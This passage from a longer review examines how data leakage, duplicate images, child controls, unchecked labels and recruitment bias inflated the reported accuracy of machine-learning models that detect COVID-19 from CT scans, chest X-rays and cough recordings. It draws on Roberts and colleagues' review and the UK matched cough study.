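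The ranking also changed, with the NASNet-based network fourth on the slice-level split and first on the patient-level split. The patient-level ranking is not reliable either, because the top six networks differ by only eight percentage points. Parsarad and colleagues do not give the number of people in the test set. If it was a fifth of the 334, and each person counts as one case, an accuracy of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 71%, which includes the accuracies of all six.

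Soares and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. Their xDNN reached 97.38% accuracy and ResNet 94.96%, a difference of 12 slices out of 496. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple rules, classified one more slice correctly than ResNet. All of these models were evaluated on the slice-level test, so their ranking may reflect how well each one matches a slice to others from the same patient.

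Leakage has also produced false rankings of models well outside medicine. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) re-examined studies that predict civil wars, where researchers believed that complex models far outperform logistic regression. Every paper that claimed this failed to reproduce because of leakage. Without the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old logistic regression models.

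### Training on one CT collection and testing on another

A patient-level split still draws the test patients from the same hospitals as the training patients. Silva and colleagues also trained on all the São Paulo slices and tested on COVID-CT, the collection that Yang and colleagues had extracted from preprints. Accuracy was 56.2% on the 203 images of the standard COVID-CT test set and 58.3% on the whole collection. Calling all 203 images negative would have scored 51.7%. When they trained on COVID-CT and tested on the São Paulo slices, accuracy was 45.3%, which is worse than guessing.

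The abstract describes this as a drop from 87.68% to 56.16%. Both figures are for the same 203 images, and the first is from a network trained on COVID-CT's own training images. But the two networks differ in design. The 87.68% is the best result among 15 variants that Silva and colleagues tested on those images, and the lowest was 75.4%. EfficientNet-B3, the design they used for the cross-collection test, reached 77.3% when trained on COVID-CT, so the like-for-like drop is about 21 points, not 31. Accuracy still fell to roughly the level of guessing, since the 95% confidence interval for 56.2% on 203 images runs from 49% to 63%.

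Silva and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in CT machines and image quality. In *Factors determining generalization in deep learning models for scoring COVID-CT images* (2021), Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues explain why COVID-CT is difficult to pair with another dataset. Its images vary in size and shape, so resizing distorts them unevenly. Images taken from PDF files have lower resolution than those exported from a scanner, and the compression differs between infected and uninfected cases.

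They also show that a model can do well on unfamiliar data. When they trained a DenseNet-121 on each of several CT collections and tested it on the others, the best F1 score was 86%. They think it helped most to have training images that all came from the same process, followed by variety in the position of the slices. One of their collections, from Mehr Hospital in Iran, has a single middle slice from each of 626 infected and 619 uninfected patients, all from the same machine. Because each patient has only one slice, splitting this collection by slice is the same as splitting it by patient.

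### Eight kinds of leakage

Data leakage means that a model learns from information it would not have when making a real prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types in three groups.

- **No clean separation of training and test data.** The study has no test set, pre-processes all the data together, selects input features on all the data, or has duplicates on both sides.
- **Illegitimate features.** The model uses an input that gives away the answer and would be unavailable or useless in practice.
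- **A test set that does not match the claim.** The test cases are older than the training cases, depend on them, or are a skewed selection.

A slice-level split belongs to the last group because the test slices depend on the training slices. Kapoor and Narayanan allow an exception when the claim is about cases with the same dependence. A program that reads more slices from patients in its training data would qualify, but one that diagnoses new patients does not.

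The other faults belong to different categories. Copies of one image that end up in both the training and test data when collections are merged are duplicates. A hospital's marker or a machine's contrast is an illegitimate feature when it reveals the label. Choosing the best of 15 model variants by their test scores breaks the separation between training and test data. A low score on another collection is not leakage, but it can show that the internal test set poorly represented the cases the claim covers.

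Kapoor and Narayanan's survey covers 17 fields in which researchers had found such errors, affecting 329 papers. Of these, 62 come from a single review of COVID-19 imaging studies. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", which would expose every type of leakage on their list. Reading the civil war papers would not have revealed any of their errors. A slice-level split is easier to catch if the paper describes what the team shuffled, although Yagis and colleagues found that many papers on brain scans document this poorly.

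### Splits in studies from 2025 and 2026

Slice-level splits are still used. Nettur, Karpurapu and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Deep Learning CNN Model for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection*, reused the São Paulo slices. They extracted features with VGG16, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, compressed and combined them, and passed them to a support vector classifier, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. They mention that the images come from 120 patients, but they split the data by image, with 2,108 for training and 373 for testing. This is the 85/15 split from the calculation above, under which nearly every test patient is also a training patient.

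Nettur and colleagues' model classified 369 of the 373 slices correctly (98.93%), compared with 351 for MobileNetV2, the best of the three single networks. They attribute the improvement to the complementary strengths of the three networks. More than four years earlier, Silva and colleagues had reached 98.5% on the same collection with a slice-level split and 86.6% with a patient-level one. The limitations that Nettur and colleagues discuss include computing requirements and the need for larger datasets, but not the split.

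Other teams now state that they separate patients. Owais, Zubair and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic fusion of a multilevel visual transformer in CNN*, merged three public collections into 5,471 images from 2,789 patients, kept each patient's images out of both training and test data at once, and reported 98.54% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. Their network analyses single slices first and then the whole sequence.

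The make-up of the data weakens this result considerably.

| Source | Infected: images (patients) | Normal: images (patients) |
|---|---|---|
| BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 2,905 (1,311) | none |
| COVID-CT | 349 (349) | 397 (397) |
| The Cancer Imaging Archive | none | 1,820 (732) |

A program that labeled every BIMCV image infected and every Cancer Imaging Archive image normal, and guessed on COVID-CT, would be about 93% accurate. The plain DenseNet that Owais and colleagues used as a baseline scored 93.5%. Their own network must have done better than guessing on COVID-CT, but that collection also has source confounding.

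The patient counts are also doubtful. Owais and colleagues count each COVID-CT image as a separate patient, although its 349 infected slices come from 216 people, so slices from the same person could still have ended up in both the training and test data. Their count of 1,311 BIMCV patients is hard to reconcile with the first release of that collection, which has 1,311 patients in total but only 163 CT studies.

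Albzour (2026) measured the effect of the train-test split in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*. The study used 10,661 microscope images of single blood cells from 73 people, some with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Cells from one person share staining and imaging conditions, much as CT slices from one scan come from the same scanner. Earlier studies that split these images at random had reported accuracies of up to 97.89%.

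Albzour trained two classifiers on features from a frozen network and changed only how the data were split into training and test sets. A further test used cells from 28 people who were not in the training data.

| Classifier | AUC, image-level split | AUC, patient-level split | AUC, 28 new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.744 |
| Support vector machine | 0.916 | 0.878 | 0.781 |

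The image-level split raised the AUC by about 0.04, far less than the gaps in the CT and MRI experiments. Albzour considers this a lower bound because a frozen network cannot adapt to individual patients, and expects a larger gap for fully trained networks, but did not test this. Separate cells are also less alike than neighbouring slices. The fall from 0.88 to below 0.80 on the 28 new people is larger than the split's effect. Similarly, in the São Paulo data, performance fell more on another collection than on new patients.

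The best model on the 28 people was a fully trained EfficientNet-B0, with an average AUC of 0.882. Albzour calculated its confidence interval, 0.767 to 0.934, by resampling the people instead of the 1,867 images. That interval overlaps those of all four competing models, including a small transformer with an average AUC of 0.640.

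## Overlapping datasets and child controls in the 2020 studies

Researchers found the flaws described so far by retraining or retesting a small number of models. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, counted how often such flaws occur across the field. Their team of clinicians and algorithm developers searched for every paper and preprint from 1 January to 3 October 2020 describing a new machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They judged none of the models they reviewed fit for clinical use.

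The preprint covers 61 papers in detail, and the journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2021, covers 62. Below, totals out of 62 come from the journal version, and totals out of 61 or a subset of those papers come from the preprint.

### From 2,212 papers to 62

The search found 2,212 papers. Pairs of reviewers kept 415 after reading the titles and abstracts, and 320 after reading the full papers. VentureBeat took the figure of 320 from the journal version. A last check left 62.

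For the last check, on documentation, the team chose eight items from CLAIM, a checklist for studies of artificial intelligence in medical imaging, and excluded any deep-learning paper that left one out. Papers that used older methods, such as logistic regression on measurements of texture, needed at least 6 of the 36 points on the Radiomic Quality Score. In the preprint's count, 215 of the 254 deep-learning papers failed. Of those, 132 did not properly explain how the researchers had chosen the final model, 125 how they had prepared the images, and 105 how they had trained the network. About a quarter of the 215 failed on a single item.

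The 132 papers did not explain how the final model was chosen, and this omission matters most for the scores. Readers could not tell whether the researchers had picked the variant with the best test result, as Silva and colleagues did on COVID-CT.

### How the reviewers rated the risk of bias

Roberts and colleagues then rated the remaining papers with PROBAST, a tool for judging whether the design of a prediction study is likely to distort its results. It covers the participants, the predictors (the model's inputs), the outcome (here usually the diagnosis) and the analysis. The preprint gives a full breakdown for three of these four domains.

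| Domain | High risk | Unclear | Low risk | Main reason for a high or unclear rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 | 10 | 6 | Patients of unknown origin, or controls unlike the infected group |
| Predictors | 4 | 38 | 19 | Nobody can inspect the features a deep network has learned |
| Outcome | 11 | 26 | 24 | Diagnoses that the researchers took over unchecked |

In the fourth domain, analysis, only ten papers had a low risk of bias. Most of the others had too few COVID-19 patients, tested on a single held-out set from the same source, or did not examine calibration (how well predicted risks match observed ones). The journal version differs little. According to HealthExec's *Growing library of literature on COVID-focused AI found wanting for usefulness*, its ratings for risk of bias in the participants domain are high for 45 papers, unclear for 11 and low for 6.

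Of the 61 papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one domain and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one, so none had a low risk in every domain. VentureBeat's statement that six papers were at low risk is true only of the participants domain.

The preprint also lists what the 37 deep-learning papers left out.

| Missing from the paper | Papers, out of 37 | Share |
|---|---|---|
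| Any analysis of the model's robustness or sensitivity | 30 | 81% |
| External validation | 29 | 78% |
| Demographics of the training and test patients | 26 | 70% |
| Statistical tests for significance or confidence intervals | 25 | 68% |
| Confidence intervals for the performance figures | 23 | 62% |
| An adequate account of limitations and biases | 22 | 59% |

VentureBeat reported that roughly half of the papers lacked the first three. It probably divided the deep-learning counts by all 62 papers, which would understate the problem. Across both kinds of model, 47 of the 61 papers had only an internal test and 13 claimed an external one.

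The datasets were also small. Of the 32 diagnosis models for which the reviewers could work out the number of images in each class, 19 had fewer than 2,000 images for development, and only six had more than 1,000 for testing.

### Children as the healthy comparison

Sixteen papers used the Kermany collection, which contains X-rays of children aged one to five from Guangzhou, as a control group for patients with COVID-19. That is a quarter of the papers reviewed and half the number that used public data. Many did not mention the children's ages. Some credited the images to "Mooney", who had uploaded a copy to Kaggle, a website where anyone can share datasets, so even a reader who knew the Guangzhou collection might not have recognized it.

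A small child's chest looks different from an adult's on an X-ray. The heart fills more of it, the ribs are more horizontal, and the ends of the arm bones have not yet fused. If every infected patient in a dataset is an adult and every control is a child, a network can separate the two groups perfectly by any of these features. A network that did this would label every adult at a clinic as infected. If 5% of those adults were infected, its sensitivity would be 100%, its specificity 0% and its accuracy 5%.

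In a press statement quoted by AuntMinnie, Roberts said that all such a model could usefully do was "tell the difference between children and adults". He attributed this to children being far less likely to catch COVID-19. The flaw would be just as serious if children caught it as often as adults, because the dataset contains no infected children and no uninfected adults.

Many papers mixed child X-rays with others, and then the inflation depends on the mixture. If c is the share of controls who are children, a is the AUC for telling infected adults from uninfected adults, and the network ranks every child below every infected adult, then

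AUC = c + (1 − c) × a

DeGrave and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found AUCs of about 0.80 when COVID-19 patients and controls came from the same hospitals. If a network with that AUC among adults also ranked every child below every COVID-19 patient, its AUC would rise to 0.90 when half the controls were children and to 0.98 when nine in ten were. A network that ranked children the same way but could not recognise COVID-19 at all would still score 0.75 when half the controls were children.

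Child X-rays can also enter a benchmark unnoticed. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) traces those in COVIDx to one of its component sources, whose images without COVID-19 come from both children and adults. No other source contributes a significant number of child X-rays to COVIDx, so the effect is probably much smaller there than in a study whose controls are all children.

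### Datasets inside other datasets

Roberts and colleagues use the name "Frankenstein dataset" for a collection assembled from other collections and issued under a new name. One of their examples merges three public collections, one of which already contains another of the three. The merged set therefore includes the inner collection's images twice, under different file names or patient numbers.

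Suppose a team shuffles a dataset that contains duplicate images and uses 80% of it for training. If a test image has a copy, there is an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. A network that has memorised its training images will correctly label any test image whose copy is among them, whatever it has learned about the disease. If 20% of the test images have a copy in the training set and the network gets 80% of the others right, its measured accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 84%. If half of the test images have a copy in the training set, its measured accuracy is 90%.

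Splitting data by patient prevents leakage between CT slices, but it fails when two collections give the same patient different IDs. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found a probable case in COVIDx. Patient 150 and patient COVID-00003a are both recorded as 28-year-old men, "previously fit and well", with six days of fever and a temperature of 39.1 °C. The COVIDx team had removed images that shared a source address, but the component datasets describe their sources inconsistently, so some copies can remain. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues describe such pairs as occasional, and a few of them would barely change the score of a network tested on 300 images.

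For the 2023 version of COVIDx, *COVIDx CXR-4*, the team removed duplicate images by comparing their hashes, which are short codes computed from each image. Resizing or recompressing an image completely changes an ordinary hash, but a perceptual hash stays similar for images that look alike. The number of positions in which two perceptual hashes differ (the Hamming distance) therefore shows how alike the images are.

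Even perceptual hashing misses many duplicates, at least among three-dimensional scans. *Dataset Collections* (2026) describes a search of 564,885 scans in 1,034 public datasets that found 118,487 pairs of duplicates. Perceptual hashing found 56,051 of these pairs, fewer than half. The researchers found the rest through checks designed for particular datasets and by manually tracing where the scans came from. They counted the 782 datasets from one repository, OpenNeuro, as a single dataset, which left 253. Of these, 107 belong to one cluster in which each dataset shares scans with at least one other. A single shared pair is enough for a link, so most of the 107 may overlap only slightly, but a team that trains on one and tests on another cannot assume that the two share no scans.

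### An external test that contained the training data

Of the 13 papers that claimed external validation, 12 used truly external data. In the other, the researchers trained their model on the Cohen collection and the Kermany child X-rays, then tested it on a third dataset that included both, apparently without knowing about the overlap.

This mistake does more harm than a duplicate in an internal test. Readers treat an external score as evidence that a model will work elsewhere, and here the model would have appeared to do as well on "new" data as on its own. A network usually does better on images it was trained on, so the external score could even be higher than the internal one. The infected patients still came from one collection and the children from another, so the test also had the same source confounding and age difference as the training data.

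Such overlaps are not apparent from the datasets' names. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues document, for example, that COVIDx takes some of its COVID-19 cases from the COVID-19 Radiography Database. A team that trained on COVIDx and tested on that database would not have a truly external test, because the two datasets share cases.

### The child X-rays in a 2026 study

The Kermany images are still in use, in one case without any images of COVID-19 patients. In *Federated learning with swarm intelligence for efficient and secure medical image analysis*, SayedElahl, Farouk and colleagues (2026) report an accuracy of 96.71% in detecting COVID-19. The team simulated federated learning among four hospitals, which train a shared model without exchanging their images. Their "COVID-19" dataset consists of the 5,856 Kermany X-rays from Guangzhou, which show children with and without pneumonia. As the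 team acknowledges, all of these X-rays date from before the pandemic.

They argue that viral pneumonia resembles COVID-19 on an X-ray, that telling viral pneumonia from healthy lungs is a relevant substitute task, and that earlier federated-learning studies used the same images. The two diseases do look alike, which is why a model trained this way could not tell COVID-19 from other pneumonias. The 96.71% result is from the best of the four simulated hospitals, and the other three reached between 93.66% and 95.02%.

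Images may also have leaked between the training and test sets. The team raised the total from 5,856 X-rays to 58,560 by making altered copies, which they describe as a way to expand both the training and the test data. They do not make clear whether they set the test images aside first. If they divided the images only after copying them, nearly every test image would have altered versions of itself in the training set.

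SayedElahl and colleagues ran an external test on 2,000 images from the COVID-19 Radiography Database, half of them from infected patients, and reached 94.2%. A fall of 2.5 points is remarkably small for a model trained without any COVID-19 cases. The networks of DeGrave and colleagues, trained on hundreds or thousands of cases, lost far more at a new hospital. SayedElahl and colleagues note that the database combines several sources, but they do not list them or mention a search for images that occur in both sets. It is therefore unknown whether the two sets share any images, and the 94.2% cannot count as evidence that the model generalises until somebody checks.

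### Labels that nobody checked

Anyone could upload images to many of the public repositories, and nothing guaranteed that a picture labelled COVID-19 came from a patient with a confirmed infection. The researchers who downloaded the images mostly took the labels as given. For that reason Roberts and colleagues rated the diagnosis in 27 of the 32 papers with public data as an unclear risk. Papers with private data did better, since 23 of 32 relied on RT-PCR or antibody tests. (Three papers used both kinds of data.)

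In some papers, the diagnosis came from the images themselves, which makes the test circular. Suppose that 69 of 100 infected patients have visible signs on their X-rays, in line with the sensitivity that Tartaglione and colleagues cite. If a radiologist labels only those 69 as infected, a network that recognises all of them has a sensitivity of 100% against these labels but 69% against swab tests. When it classes the other 31 as uninfected, those errors count as correct results.

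The comparison classes have the same weakness, because researchers commonly label other kinds of pneumonia from the image alone. According to *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, the pneumonia class in COVIDx includes every RSNA image labeled "Lung Opacity", even though opacity has causes other than pneumonia and many of these X-rays show several conditions at once.

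Some papers compare a model's accuracy with that of RT-PCR, but if RT-PCR results are used as the labels, RT-PCR is correct by definition and no model can outperform it. Roberts and colleagues consider such comparisons inappropriate and would rather test whether a model helps doctors work better or faster.

### Severe cases from journal articles

Several public collections took their images from publications, and doctors are more likely to publish severe or unusual cases. Suppose a network detects 95% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. If 80% of the infected patients in the test set have severe cases, its sensitivity is 86%. In a clinic where only 20% do, its sensitivity is 59%. Both figures are correct, but confidence intervals do not account for the difference, because they apply to the clinic only if its patients resemble those in the test set.

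Severe cases also let a model use the beam's direction as a shortcut, as in the Valencia data. A model that recognises only advanced disease is of little use, since a test helps mostly by finding the disease early.

Roberts and colleagues recommend testing models on images taken before the pandemic, which requires no swabs or new patients. Any positive result on these images is false, so the test shows whether a model recognises COVID-19 specifically or flags any cloudy lung.

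### The limits of the review

Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their documentation check excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals, including *Radiology*, *Cell* and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. They judged each paper on its text alone, even when the researchers' published code supplied the missing detail. Some of the excluded papers were preprints that might have passed after revision. The CLAIM items were also harder to satisfy than the score used to screen papers on older methods.

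The finding that no model was fit for use therefore applies to only 62 of the 415 relevant papers. The team chose those 62 because others could reproduce them, not for their high quality, as HealthExec reports. HealthExec is also wrong to describe the entire body of research as "rendered moot". Careless researchers probably also describe their work carelessly, so the excluded papers may be worse on average, but a few may be better than any in the review.

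"Not fit for use" also meant only that no paper had all three things the team looked for: a reproducible description, good practice in building the model, and enough external validation to justify wider use. The models might still have worked, but nobody had shown that they did.

The reviewers' sample-size thresholds are debatable. They rated a study at high risk of bias for sample size if it trained on fewer than 500 COVID-19 images, and at low risk if it trained on more than 2,000. For older methods they required 20 cases per input variable. They concede that such rules may not predict which deep networks overfit, since networks with far more weights than examples often generalise well. But sample size was only one of nine questions about the analysis, and the rating for participants did not depend on it.

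The review's search ended in October 2020. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* mentions that a PubMed search now returns more than 1,000 papers on deep learning for COVID-19 from chest X-rays alone, so the review leaves out most of that literature.

### The living review by Wynants and colleagues

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a broader review, begun in April 2020 and updated until July 2022. It includes models with any kind of input, such as age, blood tests or images, without first screening out badly documented papers. The last update covers 731 models or model validations from 412 studies.

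| | Roberts and colleagues | Wynants and colleagues, last update |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Diagnosis and prognosis from images | Prognosis from any data |
| Rated with PROBAST | 61 papers | 606 models or validations |
| High risk of bias | 54 (89%) | 545 (90%) |
| Low risk of bias throughout | 0 | 29 (5%) |
| Usual reasons | Unrepresentative patients, few COVID-19 cases, weak testing | Small samples (67%), poor evaluation of performance (56%) |

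The two shares at high risk of bias are almost identical, but they describe different models. Testing had become widely available after the summer of 2020, so Wynants and colleagues stopped appraising diagnostic models, including 75 based on images, after the third update. Their final 90% therefore covers models that predict outcomes such as intensive care or death, and cannot confirm the finding about detecting COVID-19 on a scan. It does show that high risk of bias was not limited to imaging models or to the papers that passed one team's documentation check.

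The two reviews differ on the best models. Wynants and colleagues name five that performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias, including the ISARIC4C Deterioration model and the Qcovid models. Even so, the C index (the same as the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome) was lower on new data, ranging from 0.77 to 0.93 in development studies at low risk of bias and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations at low risk. The ranges do not cover all the same models, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to the generalization gap.

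Van Calster's research on COVID-19 models found the worst data quality problems among those based on images, according to Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*.

### Provenance in 2025 and 2026

Roberts and colleagues recommended that the research community build a database whose curators check submissions, instead of quickly releasing data of doubtful quality. Members of the same collaboration have since developed and tested automatic quality-control tools on X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries (Selby, González Solares, Breger and colleagues, 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*).

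Quality control of this kind examines the images, not the records of where they came from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined the origin of two Kaggle datasets on stroke and diabetes. These hold tables of patient data, not images. The team scored them on nine items, such as when, where and how the data was collected. Neither dataset met any of the nine, according to QUT (2026), the university of three of the four researchers. The datasets contain thousands of duplicated patients and almost no missing values, which is unusual for real hospital records.

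Gibson and colleagues found 125 published prediction models built on these two datasets. There was evidence that three had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the models. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the papers. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that synthetic data on its site is legitimate and meant for benchmarking, not as evidence for medical decisions.

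One researcher defended using the data by citing 25 other articles that had done the same. SayedElahl and colleagues gave a similar reason for labelling the Guangzhou children as a COVID-19 dataset. Earlier use is not evidence about the data, because each team may have relied on the one before. Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, describes a "laundering effect" when reviews include such papers, since few readers check the original source.

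Some of what Roberts and colleagues asked of dataset makers in 2020 is still uncommon. *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026) describes TRAM-AI, a 14-item checklist that 33 experts agreed on, and its trial on ten public imaging datasets. Nine of the ten recorded which images belong to which patient, so researchers could split them by patient. Only three came with a standard division into training and test data.

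## Cough recordings compared with a symptom questionnaire

Studies that detect COVID-19 from sound also often have doubtful labels and unrepresentative patients, as volunteers often record themselves at home and report their own diagnosis. The software usually turns each recording into an image of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, which a network designed for images can classify much as it classifies an X-ray. But people recording themselves already know whether they have a cough or a fever, so an app could simply ask them.

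### The MIT cough model

One of the first cough apps came out in April 2020. Imran and Posokhova (2020), in *AI4COVID-19*, described a program that sends three 3-second coughs to a server and returns an answer within two minutes. They warned that it was not a clinical-grade test.

In September, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made a much bolder claim. *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* reported a sensitivity of 98.5%, a specificity of 94.2% and an AUC of 0.97. For people without symptoms, it reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.2%.

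The team had set up a website in April 2020 where anyone in the world could record a few forced coughs and answer ten multiple-choice questions. For the study, they selected all 2,660 participants who reported having COVID-19 and randomly chose the same number who did not. They trained the network on 4,256 of these people and tested it on the other 1,064.

The 98.5% applies only to people who reported an official test. According to a Johns Hopkins review posted in January 2021, *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis using only Cough Recordings*, such tests supplied 13% of the COVID-19 diagnoses. Doctors' assessments supplied 28%, and the volunteers diagnosed themselves in the other 59%. If the test set had the same mix, it contained about 69 infected people with an official test, and the network missed one of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 99.7%. The larger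 problem is that the volunteers who diagnosed themselves probably did so from their symptoms, so the network may have learned largely to recognise people who felt ill.

The 100% figure for people without symptoms is also puzzling. The team reports using only recordings from people whose symptoms had started within the previous 20 days and were continuing, but does not explain how people without symptoms met that condition.

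A cough also carries information unrelated to infection. The MIT network contains three ResNet-50 networks that Laguarta and colleagues pre-trained on other tasks. One learned to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs, with 86% accuracy, and they found its features the most useful of the three for detecting COVID-19. They did not match the infected and uninfected volunteers by country or language. If the two groups had different shares of Spanish speakers, the network could have used language to predict infection, much as X-ray models can use the source of an image.

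In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) at the University of Cambridge showed how much flawed study design can inflate measured performance. They collected coughs, breathing and speech through an app, then deliberately trained a model on data in which Italian speakers were more common among the infected. The model flagged almost every uninfected Italian speaker as infected (specificity close to zero). When they used only English speakers and kept each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, the AUC was 0.71. Designs with deliberate flaws raised it to as much as 0.90.

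MIT's *Artificial intelligence model detects asymptomatic Covid-19 infections through cellphone-recorded coughs* proposes that people cough into their phones every day before going to a classroom, factory or restaurant. To limit false alarms, Laguarta and colleagues suggest screening people in groups of 25 and sending a group for laboratory tests only if the network flags at least three members. They estimate that this would wrongly flag 1% of groups with no infections. If errors are independent, the specificities they report imply a share of about 17% (at 94.2% specificity) or 82% (at 83.2%) rather than 1%. A higher threshold would lower these shares but would also miss more infections.

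### Ninety-three published papers

Trejo Pizzo and Esteban (2021) also suggested using a cough model to screen people before a swab. In *IATos*, they collected coughs from 2,821 people through the Buenos Aires city government's WhatsApp chatbot and reported 86% accuracy.

By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that COVID-19 can be detected from sound, according to a review in Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. Of these, 75 reported an AUC or F1 score above 0.75, and 44 reported one above 0.90. The paper also lists nine widely cited datasets. Only one, for which an AUC of 0.99 was reported, had a PCR result for every case. Another contains ten people, all infected.

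### The UK study

Coppock and colleagues then tested the idea on a much larger scale as part of the British government's response to the pandemic. Between March 2021 and March 2022 they invited volunteers through NHS Test and Trace and REACT (Real-time Assessment of Community Transmission). Test and Trace, the national testing service, swabbed most people because they had reported symptoms, while REACT was a survey that swabbed random samples of people on England's patient register.

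Volunteers entered their swab's barcode on a web page, which linked them to a PCR result, and answered questions about their symptoms. They then made four recordings: a sentence ("I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea"), three sharp breaths out, one forced cough, and three forced coughs in a row. After removing incomplete or unreliable records, the team had data from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive.

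The team fixed its analysis plan and its training and test sets in advance. It compared three kinds of model, of which SSAST, a transformer network pre-trained on more than two million audio clips, usually performed best. When the team split the participants at random, with no one in both the training and test sets, SSAST reached an AUC of 0.846 on the spoken sentence. This is similar to the results in the earlier papers, but it comes from a far larger sample with PCR labels.

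### Recruitment bias

Recruitment bias arises when a study's recruitment method creates differences between infected and uninfected participants that would not exist in the wider population. Test and Trace mostly swabbed people with symptoms, so it recruited few infected people who felt well. REACT swabbed people whether or not they had symptoms, and supplied a higher proportion of uninfected volunteers. As a result, nearly all the infected volunteers had symptoms and most of the uninfected ones did not.

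Coppock and colleagues calculated how well the rule "anyone with at least one symptom has COVID-19" would perform in such a group.

| Group | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's volunteers | 96% | 27% | 0.85 |
| General population (assumed shares) | 65% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Matched test set | 93% | 93% | 0.50 |

Among the volunteers, the rule does as well as the neural network. The network could therefore have scored 0.846 by detecting any illness, whether COVID-19 or a cold. The Cambridge data have a milder form of the same bias, since 84% of infected participants reported symptoms, compared with 49% of uninfected ones. The Cambridge model also behaved somewhat like a symptom detector, finding only half of the infected people without symptoms and wrongly flagging 44% of the uninfected people with symptoms.

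Stricter test sets did not expose the problem. For one, the UK team held back particular regions, ethnic groups and first languages, and SSAST still had an AUC of 0.800. For another, it tested the same network on people who joined after 29 November 2021 and got 0.818. Participants in both sets had entered the study through the same two channels as the people in the training data, so these were weaker tests of generalization than they appear. A separately collected dataset can be a harder test. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* mentions experiments in which audio models did markedly worse on a dataset other than their own.

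### Matching step by step

Matching removes the difference in symptoms by choosing whom to test. Suppose a study has 40 infected and 40 uninfected people.

1. Sort them into groups of people with the same age band, sex and symptoms.
2. In each group, keep everyone from the smaller side and draw the same number at random from the larger side.
3. Test the classifier again on the people who remain.

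| Group | Infected | Uninfected | Kept from each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in their 30s with a cough | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Women in their 30s without symptoms | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Men in their 50s with a cough | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Men in their 50s without symptoms | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 12 |

For example, a classifier that labels everyone with a cough as infected would flag 36 of the 40 infected people before matching and clear 32 of the 40 uninfected, for an AUC of 0.85. After matching, it would flag 8 of the 12 infected people and 8 of the 12 uninfected, for an AUC of 0.50. A classifier that detected a sound specific to COVID-19 would still rank the four infected women with a cough above the four uninfected women with a cough, so its AUC would stay high. Matching also shrinks the test from 80 people to 24.

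Coppock and colleagues matched people on ten-year age band, gender, recruitment channel and six yes-or-no items: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom. This left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people.

### The scores after matching

On the matched test set, the AUC for the spoken sentence was 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644). The often quoted fall from 0.846 to 0.619 compares two networks that had different training sets as well as different test sets. The middle column below gives the second network's score on the test set with held-back regions and ethnic groups, before matching.

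| Recording | Random split | Same network as in the matched test, unmatched people | Matched test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Breathing out | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.581 |

With the same network, the score for the spoken sentence falls by 0.18 instead of 0.23. The headline figures also overstate how well cough recordings performed, since they scored lower than speech throughout. In the matched test, classification from a single cough, the kind of recording that had drawn most of the excitement, was little better than guessing.

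The network might have done poorly because its training data had trained it to detect symptoms. To check this, the team also trained it on a matched set of 2,599 infected and 2,599 uninfected people. The AUC for the spoken sentence rose only to 0.635, although the smaller training set may have limited the improvement. The method also did not clearly work well in any subgroup. In 84 of the 88 largest groups of matched people, the confidence interval for the AUC included 0.62.

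An AUC of 0.62 is still above chance, and it could come from the disease or from something the team did not record, such as background noise or an unreported symptom. In one check, the team replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. With no infected voices left, the AUC of a simpler model fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which is still above the chance level of 0.50, so some of its score probably came from unrecorded differences. Coppock and colleagues call these checks inconclusive.

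### The questionnaire as a baseline

A person deciding whether to stay at home can answer a few questions about symptoms in a minute, so an audio test is useful to them only if it improves on those answers. The questionnaire is therefore the relevant baseline for a cough model, as a radiologist's reading is for an X-ray model.

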